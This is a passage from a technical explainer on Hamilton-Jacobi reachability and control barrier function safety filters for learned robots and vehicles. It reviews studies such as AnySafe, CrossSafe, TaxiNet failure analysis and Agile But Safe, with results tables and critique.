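B(f(s, a)) ≥ α B(s),

where α is now a fixed number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With α = 0, every action that leaves B at zero or above is acceptable. The closer α is to 1, the more slowly B may fall, and the earlier the filter starts to correct.

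The safety value V can serve as B wherever V is not negative. In this example, the car is again on a dry road, travelling at 20 metres per second, and its braking strength is set once a second. The driver would rather coast. The table shows the weakest braking that the filter accepts, in metres per second squared. The last column uses a margin of +1 in front of the wall and −1 behind it.

| Distance to the wall | V | α = 0 | α = 0.85 | α = 0.85, margin of ±1 |
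|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 70 m | 30 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

When the margin is the distance, α = 0.85 makes the car brake gently from far away. If the margin is ±1 instead, V is +1 in every recoverable state, so α has no effect and the filter doesn't intervene until the last moment. A failure classifier trained on yes-or-no labels behaves much like the ±1 margin.

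In their follow-up paper on latent control barrier functions, Nakamura and colleagues report the same effect for a simulated car that steers from images. Changing α from 0.7 to 0.95 left the average steering correction at 1.3 with the classifier as the margin, but lowered it from 1.3 to 1.1 with a smooth margin.

The researchers smooth the margin with a loss that they borrow from generative adversarial networks, a family of models that learn to produce realistic images:

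L = λ₁(average ℓ of failed images − average ℓ of safe images) + λ₂ · average of (‖∇ℓ‖ − β)² + λ₃ L_sign.

The first term pushes the margins of safe and failed images apart. The second keeps the slope of ℓ near a small number β at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. Adding 5 to every margin would change neither term, so a third term, L_sign, is needed to make ℓ zero at the edge of the failure set. It penalises outputs with the wrong sign.

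The new loss cut the largest jump in ℓ between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the share of all states that the margin wrongly labelled safe rose too, from 0.6% to 1.0%. The barrier filter's 45% reduction in correction size is relative to a switching filter with the same smooth margin, which made larger corrections than the switching filter with a classifier margin. Relative to a barrier filter with the classifier margin, the reduction is only about 15%.

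The results with the bag of sweets are more convincing. The researchers chose three starting positions. The task policy always grasped the bag dangerously from the first, always grasped it safely from the second, and had mixed results from the third. Each filter had 20 trials from each position. Every method lifted the bag every time from the safe position, so the table lists safe lifts only for the other two positions.

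| Filter | Dangerous start, safe lifts | Mixed start, safe lifts | All starts, spills | All starts, stalls | All starts, safe lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15% | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 10% | 5% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0% | 15% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill. With the first two, the robot stalled instead of spilling, so it completed the task no more often than without a filter. The third, which used the smooth margin, steered the arm to a safer grasp. The robot still stalled in 60% of the trials from the mixed start, because the filter's corrections sometimes took the arm to positions that the task policy had not learned to handle.

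The critic's training data also matter. The researchers let the task policy control about half of the imagined training runs. In a separate lifting test without this change, the barrier filter allowed erratic movements and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

A good critic also makes the filter fast enough to use. The filter samples thousands of actions and discards those that fail the condition. The critic can rate 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the results of 30 actions with the world model took 115 milliseconds, and the computer ran out of memory at 50 actions.

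The theorem behind the smooth margin gives weaker support than these results do. It requires γL_f to be below 1. With the robot's γ of 0.995, this means no step can stretch the distance between two states by more than about half a percent. Contact easily breaks this condition, since a tiny difference in grip can decide whether a bag slips. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a latent space.

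The slope of V also matters for the adaptive filter. If V is flat almost everywhere, the lowest value within the radius stays close to the value at the centre until the radius crosses the edge of the unsafe set, so large prediction errors would barely change the filter's behaviour. Cao and Bansal trained their margin with the smooth method.

### Which of these faults could a user notice?

Someone supervising the robot could notice two of the faults in data the robot already collects. Disagreement among the extra networks can warn of an unfamiliar situation before the robot acts, but it can miss errors that all the networks share, as on the slippery patch. Prediction error shows that the model was wrong even in those cases, but only after the robot has acted.

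A poorly shaped V is also visible in the records. The value stays almost constant for most of a run and then drops below zero within a few steps, and the filter makes large, late corrections. Frequent stalls are another sign.

A hazard that the sensors don't show is much harder to notice. A pan of overheating wax may look just as the model predicts, so both warning signals can stay low. The mutual information test has to be done before deployment and needs labels that reflect the hidden quantity, so someone must already suspect that temperature matters and have measured it.

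None of the remedies can supply a definition of failure that is missing from the labels. Suppose a kitchen robot wipes a board that held raw chicken and then wipes a clean plate with the same cloth. If the training recordings contain many such wipes and nobody labelled them as failures, the situation is familiar, the plate looks as predicted, and a smoother margin is still positive. An infrared camera would not show the bacteria either. The filter would let the robot continue, and all of its warning signals could stay low.

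## Can the definition of failure be changed without retraining?

A safety value function V is computed for one failure set. The margin ℓ, which defines that set, enters the equation for V at every step, so a new danger in one place can change V in states far away. Suppose a robot sweeping clutter across a table must keep it out of the left corner. The next day, its owner wants the clutter in the left corner and nothing in the right one. The old V now blocks the task and doesn't protect the right corner.

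Removing a danger from the definition of failure can only raise the margins and therefore the true V, so the old V is at worst too cautious. If a danger is added, however, the old V can still be positive in states where failure is now unavoidable.

### Why two value functions cannot simply be merged

If an engineer computes V for each danger in advance and takes the smaller value when two apply, the result misses states like that of the car between the wall and the lorry, where either danger can be avoided but not both. For example, suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide, which can steer but not stop, drives along a corridor 2 metres wide. Further on, a crate fills the left half of the corridor and a puddle fills the right half. If only hitting the crate counts as a failure, the robot can hug the right wall and pass the crate with 0.4 metres to spare, so V is 0.4. If only the puddle counts, V is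 also 0.4. The smaller value is therefore 0.4, but when both count, the robot can do no better than drive down the middle and overlap each obstacle by 0.3 metres, so the true value is −0.3.

In symbols, with A for the crate and B for the puddle,

max over policies of min{ worst ℓ_A, worst ℓ_B } ≤ min{ V_A, V_B }.

The value on the left requires one policy to avoid both dangers, while the merged value on the right uses the best policy for each danger separately, and those policies may steer in opposite directions. The merged value can therefore be too high but never too low, so its only errors are unsafe states labeled as safe. Control barrier functions have the same problem. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) points out that each condition may have an action that satisfies it even when no single action satisfies them all, and *Compositions of Multiple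 Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) calls such combinations its main challenge.

Merging the margins before computing V avoids the error, as it did for the wall and the lorry. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) explains that other rules work in the same way, with the maximum of two margins expressing "at least one condition must hold" and a change of sign expressing "not". If at least two of three conditions must hold, the combined margin is the second largest of the three. But each new combination needs its own V. Ten possible dangers give 1,023 combinations, too many to train one by one.

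### The constraint as an input

The alternative is to train a single value function that takes a description c of the constraint as a second input:

V(s; c) = min{ ℓ(s; c), max over a of V(f(s, a); c) }.

The description c stays the same throughout a run. For the braking car, c could be the wall's position. If x is the car's position and v is its speed, then V = c − x − v²/10. At x = 0 and v = 20 metres per second, V is 10 for a wall at 50 metres and −10 for a wall at 30 metres, and there is no need to solve for V again when the wall moves. If c lists several dangers, ℓ(s; c) is the smallest of their margins, so an exact solution handles the corridor correctly.

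Solving the reachability problem on a grid requires an extra dimension for each number in c, which describes the constraint. A neural network can instead take c as an extra input, and training samples a different constraint for each simulated run. Deciding what c should be is harder when the robot sees only images and the failure can't be described by coordinates.

### An example image

*AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, extends the latent safety filter with a constraint that the user supplies as a picture of the unwanted outcome. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_c. A small network P, the projector, then reduces both z_c and the current latent state z to the features that matter for failure. The margin is

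ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(P(z), P(z_c)),

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A state counts as a failure if this margin is at or below a threshold δ. To train V, the researchers treat any image in the world model's recordings as a possible constraint.

The projector learns from pairs of images with known similarity. For a simulated car, the researchers set the similarity to 1 − D²/√2, with a minimum of −1, where D is the distance in metres between the car's positions in the two images. Positions half a metre apart have a similarity of 0.82, and positions a metre apart have a similarity of 0.29.

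The user can choose δ after training. Subtracting δ from every margin lowers V by exactly δ, even with discounting, because every term in the equation shifts by the same amount. If the braking car must now stop 5 metres short of the wall, its value at 50 metres drops from 10 to 5. To choose δ, someone labels pairs of images as similar or not, and conformal prediction finds a threshold that catches a chosen share of similar pairs. To catch 99.5%, given 1,000 similar pairs, the threshold is the 996th smallest margin. This guarantee covers only the similarity score, but Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned V and assume that V's errors are small.

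They tested the filter with 50 constraint images of the simulated car, where failure meant coming within half a metre of the position shown. They computed the correct answers on a grid. The last column covers 250 starting states from which the car could have stayed safe. The filters with one fixed constraint were tested only on that constraint.

| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | F1 | Safe runs |
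|---|---|---|---|
| True position, any constraint | 5.0% | 0.982 | 98.8% |
| Images, one constraint, classifier | 4.1% | 0.980 | 90.8% |
| Images, one constraint, similarity | 8.0% | 0.975 | 90.4% |
| *AnySafe* | 8.2% | 0.971 | 92.4% |
| *AnySafe* without the projector | 48.0% | 0.933 | 83.6% |
| *AnySafe* with nine stored constraints | 22.1% | 0.929 | 90.4% |

In this test, false safes doubled when a similarity score replaced the classifier, but hardly rose further when the constraint became an input that the user could change without retraining. The version in the last row trained on only nine typical constraints and, at run time, replaced the user's image with the closest of them, and its false safes nearly tripled.

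In a test with a real robot arm that swept chocolates with a brush, the user's image showed where the chocolates must not go. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps that came close to the forbidden place. With *AnySafe*, the chocolates were too close to it in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse, as expected, because some test images showed places between those regions. In those cases, none of the fixed filters recognised the danger, but *AnySafe* did.

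The arm's projector learned similarity from the positions of the chocolates in the image. A user can therefore change which location is forbidden, but a picture of a crushed chocolate would still give the filter only a location. To change the kind of failure, someone has to define a new similarity and train again. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that the method adapts only to images like those the world model was trained on.

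### A sentence

Unlike a picture, a sentence can name the object that matters. But robot policies don't reliably follow a rule that is just added to their instructions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives an example with π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. When told not to hit or grasp any object, π0.5 still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a white box on the way.

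They therefore trained a separate filter that receives the sentence. The part of π0.5 that processes images and language turns two camera views, the arm's pose and the sentence into 968 vectors, and the filter uses their average. They trained the critic and the safety policy with the discounted safety equation. At run time, the user types a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". If the critic rates the proposed action as unsafe, the filter samples alternatives and picks the one closest to the proposed action among those the critic rates as safe.

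In two of the simulated tasks, the arm had to move a block or wipe up dirt without touching the named objects. In the third, it had to stack blocks in a given colour order, with an instruction such as "grasp the red cube" at each stage. The task policy ignored the constraint. The table compares the single filter with separate filters, one for each object or colour, over 50 scenes per task. When it used the privileged state, the single filter received the constraint as a code instead of a sentence.

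| Filter | Moving: collisions | Moving: success | Wiping: collisions | Wiping: dirt removed | Three blocks: right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% | 0% |
| Separate filters, images | 56% | 54% | 58% | 6% | 74% |
| Single filter, images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% | 80% |
| Separate filters, privileged state | 48% | 62% | 18% | 15% | 80% |
| Single filter, privileged state | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% | 82% |

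Most differences between the single and separate filters are only a few scenes and could be chance. The exception is the wiping task with the privileged state, where there were 24 collisions with the single filter and 9 with the separate ones. Collisions were still common with both kinds of filter. In the moving task, collisions with the single filter were just as frequent with the privileged state as with images, so poor vision cannot be the only cause.

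Tabbara and colleagues report that when two forbidden objects stood close together, the arm sometimes steered away from one and into the other. They don't say whether this happened with the separate filters, which can make the corridor error, or with the single filter, which should have learned to avoid that error.

The stacking results are weaker evidence about safety than they look. The margin in that task is about 5 centimetres minus the distance from the gripper to the right block, so nearly every run begins inside the failure set and the filter has to move the gripper out of it. That makes it a reaching task, which mainly tests whether the sentence picks out the right target.

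The researchers steered the arm towards a named object in one run and an unnamed one in another, to check that the filter wasn't just avoiding everything. They then repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which had appeared in the filter's training.

| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, familiar | 26% | 74% |
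| Moving, unfamiliar | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, unfamiliar | 56% | 70% |

The researchers call this partial transfer, which seems generous for the moving task, where the gap between named and unnamed objects shrank from 48 percentage points to 8. Colours transferred better. With two unfamiliar colours, the arm kept the right order in 82% of three-block runs, although with four blocks the rate fell from 64% to 44%. With cylinders in unfamiliar colours, the rate was 72%.

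The filter is also slow. Sampling and rating the alternatives takes about 220 milliseconds per step, but the control loop allows only 50. The simulator paused while the filter ran, which a real arm could not do. Switching directly to the safety policy takes 43 milliseconds, but the simulated arm completed fewer of the three-block stacks that way.

### Who specifies the failure when the user writes a sentence?

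The user's sentence only selects which objects go into a formula that the researchers wrote. During training, that formula computed the margin from the simulator's coordinates, as the distance between the arm and the named objects less a small clearance. The filter would not be able to interpret "Don't make a mess", because no margin in training corresponded to it. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filter covers only the types of constraint on which it trained.

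They had hoped that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could supply the margin instead. They showed eleven such models 250 images of failures and 250 of safe scenes. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 76% of the images correctly but recognised only 56% of the failures. GPT-5.5 recognised 53%, and two other models recognised none. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 86% but also called most safe scenes failures. Newer models may do better, but a margin function with these error rates would leave many failures out of the failure set, and all of those errors would carry over to V.

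The encoder also has to connect the words to the right objects. In one test, the instruction said "cube" but the scene contained only cylinders in place of the blocks to be stacked. A program that looks up objects by name can report that one doesn't exist, but the learned filter always produces a value. It apparently identified the objects by colour, and the arm kept the right order in 64% of runs, compared with about half expected from a filter that chose between the two blocks at random. Tabbara and colleagues note that whether the filter should have refused or taken the nearest match depends on what the user meant.

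If an instruction to avoid "the bottle" could refer to either of two bottles, the filter can avoid both, though this restricts movement more. This approach fails for "grasp the cube", where every position away from the right cube counts as a failure. If two separate cubes must both be treated as the right one, every position is a failure, so someone has to ask the user which cube they meant.

### The same failure on another robot

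Changing the robot also invalidates V, even if the failure stays the same. A longer arm moves differently, and its elbow may hit a box that a shorter arm would clear. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter for several two-armed robots. A fixed, pretrained encoder processes colour and depth images together with the position of each arm segment. The new parts of the network rate the danger to each segment and output a movement for each joint, so they can handle arms with different numbers of joints. At run time, the user supplies a file describing the robot's segments, joints and speed limits, but cannot change the constraint, which is always to avoid one drinks box on the table.

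The researchers simulated five robots and five tasks. They trained five filters, each on four robots, and tested each filter on those four and on the one left out. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Robot included in training | Robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
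| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Mean | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

On average, the filter kept a little over half of its benefit on a new robot. Piper did worse with the filter than without it. The gain was small on Franka-Panda, which is the hardest test because it has seven joints per arm and the others have six. Two robots had fewer collisions when they were left out of training than when they were included, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are large. The 13.3% for Aloha-AgileX is less impressive because the robot completed only about 2% of its tasks with that filter, compared with 24% without one.

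Training on more than one robot helped somewhat. Filters trained on a single robot had collisions in 54.4% of runs on the other four. Tabbara and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and they note that the encoder's pretraining data may have included the robots they left out of the filters' training.

The discount factor may explain some of the remaining collisions. All versions used γ = 0.9 and acted 25 times a second. If the margins were ±1, this γ would give only six steps of warning, or about a quarter of a second. The real margins are distances, so the warning time differs, but a moving arm may need more than a quarter of a second to stop or change course.

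## Where has it been used on learned robots and vehicles?

Engineers have applied reachability analysis to learned controllers to find the situations in which a finished controller fails, to guard a controller while it runs, and to shape a controller during training. Several of these studies compute V for one particular policy π instead of for the best possible one. The one-step equation then has no maximum over actions:

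V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), V(f(s, π(s))) }.

V is now the worst margin that will occur under this policy, as in the λ-reachability experiments with a humanoid robot. Suppose a driver always brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a road that allows 5. At 20 metres per second and 45 metres from the wall, the best possible driver stops 5 metres short of it, so the ordinary V is 5. This driver needs 50 metres to stop, so the policy's V is −5. A policy's unsafe set therefore contains the ordinary unsafe set plus the states where this policy fails but a better one would not.

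### An aircraft that steers by camera

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, examined TaxiNet, a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on a runway's centreline. The aircraft is a simulated Cessna that rolls at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway's direction. A short formula turns the two estimates into a turning rate.

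The aircraft fails if it is 10 metres or more from the centreline, so the margin is 10 metres minus its sideways distance. The state consists of that distance, the position along the runway and the heading. Three dimensions are few enough to solve the equation on a grid, but the equation requires π(s), which depends on the camera image, and nobody has a formula for the image from a given state.

But the grid method needs the policy's action only at the grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal placed the aircraft at each of about a million points (101 × 101 × 101) in a flight simulator, rendered the picture, ran the network on it and stored the turning rate. They then used the stored rates in an ordinary grid computation.

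Each state in the resulting unsafe set has a corresponding image from the simulated camera, so the set also provides images that precede a failure. Searching for these images directly would involve 216,000 numbers per image, and most combinations of those numbers don't look like a runway. Searching over states involves three numbers per state and produces only images that the simulated camera could take.

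Even a perfect network could not keep an aircraft on the runway if it starts at the edge and points outwards. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore computed a second unsafe set for an ideal network that always reports the true position and heading. This set lay inside the first, and the states found only in the first are unsafe because of TaxiNet's errors in estimating position and heading. They then looked through the pictures from the unsafe set by hand.

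Many of the failures came from near the edge of the runway with the aircraft facing away from the centre, where the camera sees little of the runway and the network's estimates are poor. The unsafe set was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera on the right wing has a narrower view of the runway from there.

At one place along the runway, the unsafe set was unusually large. The network had misidentified a painted marking at the side as the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also stayed on at night from the same starting state, because the marking was too dark to see. When they brightened only the marking in the night image, the network's error grew with the brightness. Elsewhere, the network performed worse at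 night because it could no longer detect the real centreline.

The patch and the brightened marking make this explanation convincing. The unsafe set shows where the controller fails but not why, and a person looking through the failing pictures could easily settle on an unrelated feature.

The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would take 67.5 days. That is the right comparison for a tester who wants a complete map, but simulating runs from random starting points finds a single example much sooner. Random testing needed 145 runs on average to hit the marking failure once, which takes about a quarter of an hour at six seconds per run. Unlike a single example, the map shows how far the failure extends and lets a tester quickly compare morning with night.

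The researchers repeated the analysis for a wheeled robot that navigates offices using a camera. The robot's state has five dimensions, and the failure is a collision before it reaches its goal, so they computed a reach-avoid set. The robot cut corners too closely near furniture and tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow. It also drove into one particular wall, but stopped when the researchers changed the wall's colour to match another wall. The grid had about 24 million points, and the computation took 6.5 days, nearly all of it spent rendering images and running the network.

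### Labelling pictures by what happens next

This analysis needs a simulator and the true state, so it can't detect failures while an aircraft taxis on an unfamiliar runway. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) used the analysis to train a detector that needs only the current camera image.

Leaving the runway is easy to define, but people could not reliably label the pictures from which TaxiNet will go on to leave it, because a harmless-looking marking can be the cause. The sign of V provides the labels instead, and a network learns to recognise these pictures. In the bag-of-sweets example, people labelled the failure itself and the computation found the situations that lead to it, whereas here a formula defines the failure.

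Gupta and colleagues computed 12 unsafe sets, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. They sampled 20,000 states for each combination, which gave 240,000 labelled pictures without any manual work. They tested the detector at a time of day not in the training data, on the same three runways and two new ones, San Francisco and Newark. It caught between 90% and 97% of the dangerous pictures, depending on the runway and the clouds.

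They also tried two more obvious ways to label pictures. One marks a picture as dangerous if TaxiNet's estimate is far off. This can mislabel pictures, because the aircraft can recover from a large error if the estimates from later pictures steer it back, while a small error can be enough to take it off the runway. The other trains five versions of TaxiNet and marks the pictures on which they disagree. In some dangerous states, all five gave similar wrong estimates with high confidence, much like the networks in the robot that drove onto a slippery patch.

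In a follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replaced the grid with DeepReach, so that one network covers all times of day and cloud conditions for a runway. A single network for all five runways did not train stably. The researchers also used conformal prediction to choose the detector's threshold, aiming to catch 99.5% of dangerous pictures. The table shows averages over the five runways.

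| Detector | Dangerous pictures caught | All pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, standard threshold | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, calibrated threshold | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| The same, recalibrated on the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

The calibrated threshold missed its target slightly because the guarantee holds only for pictures like those used for calibration, which included neither the new runways nor the evening. Recalibration met the target, but it needs labelled pictures from the place where the aircraft will operate. Calibration also leads to false alarms. On the San Francisco runway under a clear sky, the calibrated detector caught 99.9% of the dangerous pictures but classified only 72.3% of all pictures correctly, so it raised false alarms on more than a quarter of them.

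Its misses cluster near the boundary of the unsafe set, where two nearly identical images can have different outcomes. It also did badly on the runways where TaxiNet is least reliable. Yellow lines on these runways cause TaxiNet's errors, and no runway in the training data had such lines.

### What the aircraft does after an alarm

In both studies, the aircraft slows by 0.01 metres per second each time the detector flags a picture, while TaxiNet keeps steering. On one runway, the share of states from which the aircraft leaves the runway was 25.75% without this slowdown, 18.24% with the 2023 detector and 14.83% with the 2024 one.

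More than half of the failures remain, and the gentle braking may explain many of them. The full system ran at 25 images a second. If the detector flagged every image, the aircraft would slow by a quarter of a metre per second each second, and would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. Slowing down helps even before the aircraft stops, because the simulated aircraft can turn at the same rate at any speed and so turns more tightly when it is slow. But the benefit may look larger than it is, because the analysis covers only 8 or 10 seconds, and an aircraft still drifting towards the edge at the end of that time counts as safe.

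Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fallback that replaces the camera's estimates with satellite positioning whenever the detector raises an alarm. The fallback made the unsafe set much smaller, even with noise added to the position. It is probably the sounder remedy, since it does not rely on the image that caused the controller's error.

The failures can also be used to improve the controller. Chakraborty and colleagues added pictures from the unsafe set, along with the aircraft's true position and heading, to TaxiNet's training data and trained it further. The unsafe set shrank by 20%. On a runway that appeared in none of the added pictures, the network's average error fell by 10%, but some starting states that had been safe became unsafe. The aircraft still failed where another runway merges from the right, which none of the added pictures showed. A retrained controller therefore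 needs a new analysis, and the researchers completed only one round. All the taxiing results come from a simulator.

### A four-legged robot at full speed

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a learned value to govern a physical Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. Its task policy, called the agile policy, runs the robot to a goal at up to 3.1 metres per second. Training penalised collisions, but the robot still collided too often among dense obstacles under this policy.

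The failure set contains every state in which something touches the robot's body, thighs or calves, or hits its feet from the side. The simulator detects whether such contact occurs, so nobody has to write a distance formula for a moving body with 12 joints. The target set contains the states within half a metre of the goal. He and colleagues train a network on the discounted reach-avoid equation, using the agile policy's action instead of the best action.

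Because the agile policy is fixed, the researchers could first record 200,000 simulated runs and then train V on the recordings. V's inputs are the robot's velocity and rotation, the goal's position, and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays in front of the robot. A separate network estimates these distances from a depth camera, and V doesn't receive the camera image or any joint data.

The agile policy runs while V is above 0.05. When V falls to 0.05 or below, a program searches for velocities at which V would be above 0.05 again and picks the one that brings the robot closest to the goal. A second learned policy, the recovery policy, then tries to reach that velocity as fast as it can. V describes the agile policy, so the search is for a velocity from which the agile policy could safely continue. The search does not account for the time the robot needs to reach the new velocity, so the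 robot may hit the obstacle before it has slowed down enough.

Tairan He and colleagues tested this in simulation with eight obstacles in a much tighter space than in most training runs. For comparison, they also trained a policy with a limit on collisions during training. The speeds are averages over successful runs.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
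| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 |
| Agile policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 |
| Collision limit in training | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 |

The recovery policy prevented about three-quarters of the collisions, but the robot reached the goal barely more often. Most of the runs that would have ended in a collision instead ended with the robot stuck among the obstacles. That is an improvement for a robot near people, though not a complete solution. Slower running does not fully explain the drop in collisions, because a more cautious version of the agile policy ran at 2.04 metres per second without the recovery policy and still collided in 15.5% of runs.

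The yes-or-no contact signal caused a problem like the one with failure classifiers. With margins of +1 and −1, V missed collisions at the sides of obstacles. To fix this, He and colleagues lowered the margin in equal steps from 0.8 to −1 over the last ten time steps before a contact. In an exact, undiscounted solution, this would not change the sign of V on a run that collides before it reaches the target, since V is already negative there. With the network, the change cut collisions from 14.7% to 5.7%.

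The physical robot ran all computation on board. It made ten runs each in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and an outdoor area, and succeeded in at least nine in each place. It collided once in the corridor, with an object that the ray network had not detected. It also dodged people and a moving pushchair. These trials show that the method still works when moved from simulation to hardware, but they are too few to measure how safe it is, because a robot that collides in 5.7% of runs would still complete ten runs without a collision more than half of the time.

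He et al. trained V only with stationary obstacles. They warn that a moving obstacle may still hit the robot if it is faster than the robot can move under the recovery policy. The robot also can't see obstacles approaching from behind.

### Obstacles that nobody mapped in advance

The value for the Go1 depends on what one agile policy would do. Derajić instead trains networks to approximate the ordinary V, which assumes the robot takes the best available action. The networks' input is the obstacles the robot currently detects. The failure set is again defined by distance to obstacles.

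Derajić computes the margin directly and uses a network to learn only the correction to subtract from it. Because the correction can't be negative, the predicted safe set never includes a detected obstacle, however wrong the network is. But the network can still mark a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable. For the car at 30 metres and 20 metres per second, the right amount to subtract is 40. If the network outputs 25, V is 5 instead of −10, and a car that can't avoid a collision is marked as safe.

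Two methods use V in *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall and its controller plans one second ahead. Coasting would bring the car to 30 metres from the wall. A planner that checks only distance would accept this plan, but one that requires V to be at least zero in the final state would reject it, because V is −10 there. A longer plan would also reveal the problem, but would take longer to compute.

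Another pair uses V as a control barrier function in a safety filter. For moving obstacles, Derajić learns a value for the robot and a single obstacle, then combines the values for all obstacles in view. This works for any number of obstacles, but it can miss unsafe states like that of the car between the wall and the lorry.

These methods avoided collisions better than purely geometric and hand-designed methods in simulations and hardware experiments on ground and flying robots. The advantage was largest with short planning horizons and moving obstacles, which is consistent with the car example. All four methods get their training data from a grid, so they work only for robots with few state dimensions. A fifth method replaces the grid with a search through sequences of extreme control inputs and produced candidate barrier functions for systems with up to 13 dimensions.

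### Reachability as a constraint during training

A filter needs V for as long as the robot operates, but V can instead be used only during training, to influence the policy. The usual framework for this is *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the policy maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected total cost below a limit.

A common way to solve such problems is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward. Training raises the weight λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, so the designer chooses a limit instead of a penalty. The collision limit in the Go1 comparison worked this way. A cost that counts only collisions is incurred only after the mistake, while a cost based on V is incurred as soon as the system enters the unsafe set. Ganai and colleagues' 2024 survey covers earlier algorithms of this kind.

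Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, apply the idea to a car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. A swerve can avoid the obstacle and still send the car into a spin, so their failure set contains both events. One margin is the gap between two rectangles that represent the car and the obstacle. The other measures whether the car's sideways and turning motion is still stable, given its speed and how much grip the tyres have left. After scaling the two to similar sizes, the researchers combine them:

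ℓ = −(1/κ) ln( exp(−κℓ₁) + exp(−κℓ₂) ).

This is a smooth approximation of the smaller margin, and it is always slightly lower. The difference is largest, at (ln 2)/κ, when the two margins are equal.

Jiang and colleagues learned V from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres that five professional drivers made in a production car. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the data to about 4.4 million steps. The recordings contain only the actions that the drivers took, and a network's estimates for untried actions can be far too optimistic. Jiang and colleagues therefore pull V towards the values of the better recorded actions instead of taking the maximum over all actions. In training, errors where V is too low get a weight of 0.8, and errors where it is too high get a weight of 0.2.

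Their theory includes a worst-case disturbance, but the learning rule uses only the next recorded state. The learned V therefore reflects the conditions the drivers met rather than the worst that could happen on such a road.

The cost is zero where V is at least zero and otherwise rises in proportion to −V, up to a maximum of 1. The limit on the expected discounted total is also 1, so V guides the policy but doesn't provide the proof that comes with a filter, and the policy may still spend a little time in the unsafe set if that earns enough reward.

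The simulated car had to pass an obstacle 40 metres down the road and return to its lane. The researchers compared their method with one that bases the cost on the current margin and another that adjusts λ more simply. They trained each method with ten random seeds.

| Training method | No collision | Reached the goal | Mean steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from V | 100% | 100% | 0.093 |
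| Cost from the current margin | 100% | 70% | 0.103 |
| Cost from V, simpler adjustment of λ | 100% | 90% | 0.115 |

No method collided, so the experiment can't show that reachability prevents collisions. The methods differed after the obstacle, where a run failed if the car left the road or turned too far. Even that difference is uncertain, because if each seed stands for one run, two equally good methods would produce a gap as large as ten successes against seven in about one comparison in five.

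Jiang and colleagues then tested the trained policy in the production car at about 15 metres per second, on a surface with roughly a third of the grip of a dry road and with the car's electronic stability control switched off. Stopping by braking alone would have taken about 38 metres. In the one comparison they report with a conventional system that plans a path and follows it, both systems avoided the obstacle. The learned policy's peak steering angle was 5 degrees, compared with 11 for the conventional system, and its peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24. The learned policy drove more smoothly in that run, but the two systems differ in almost every respect, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to V.

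### How far beyond collisions and falls?

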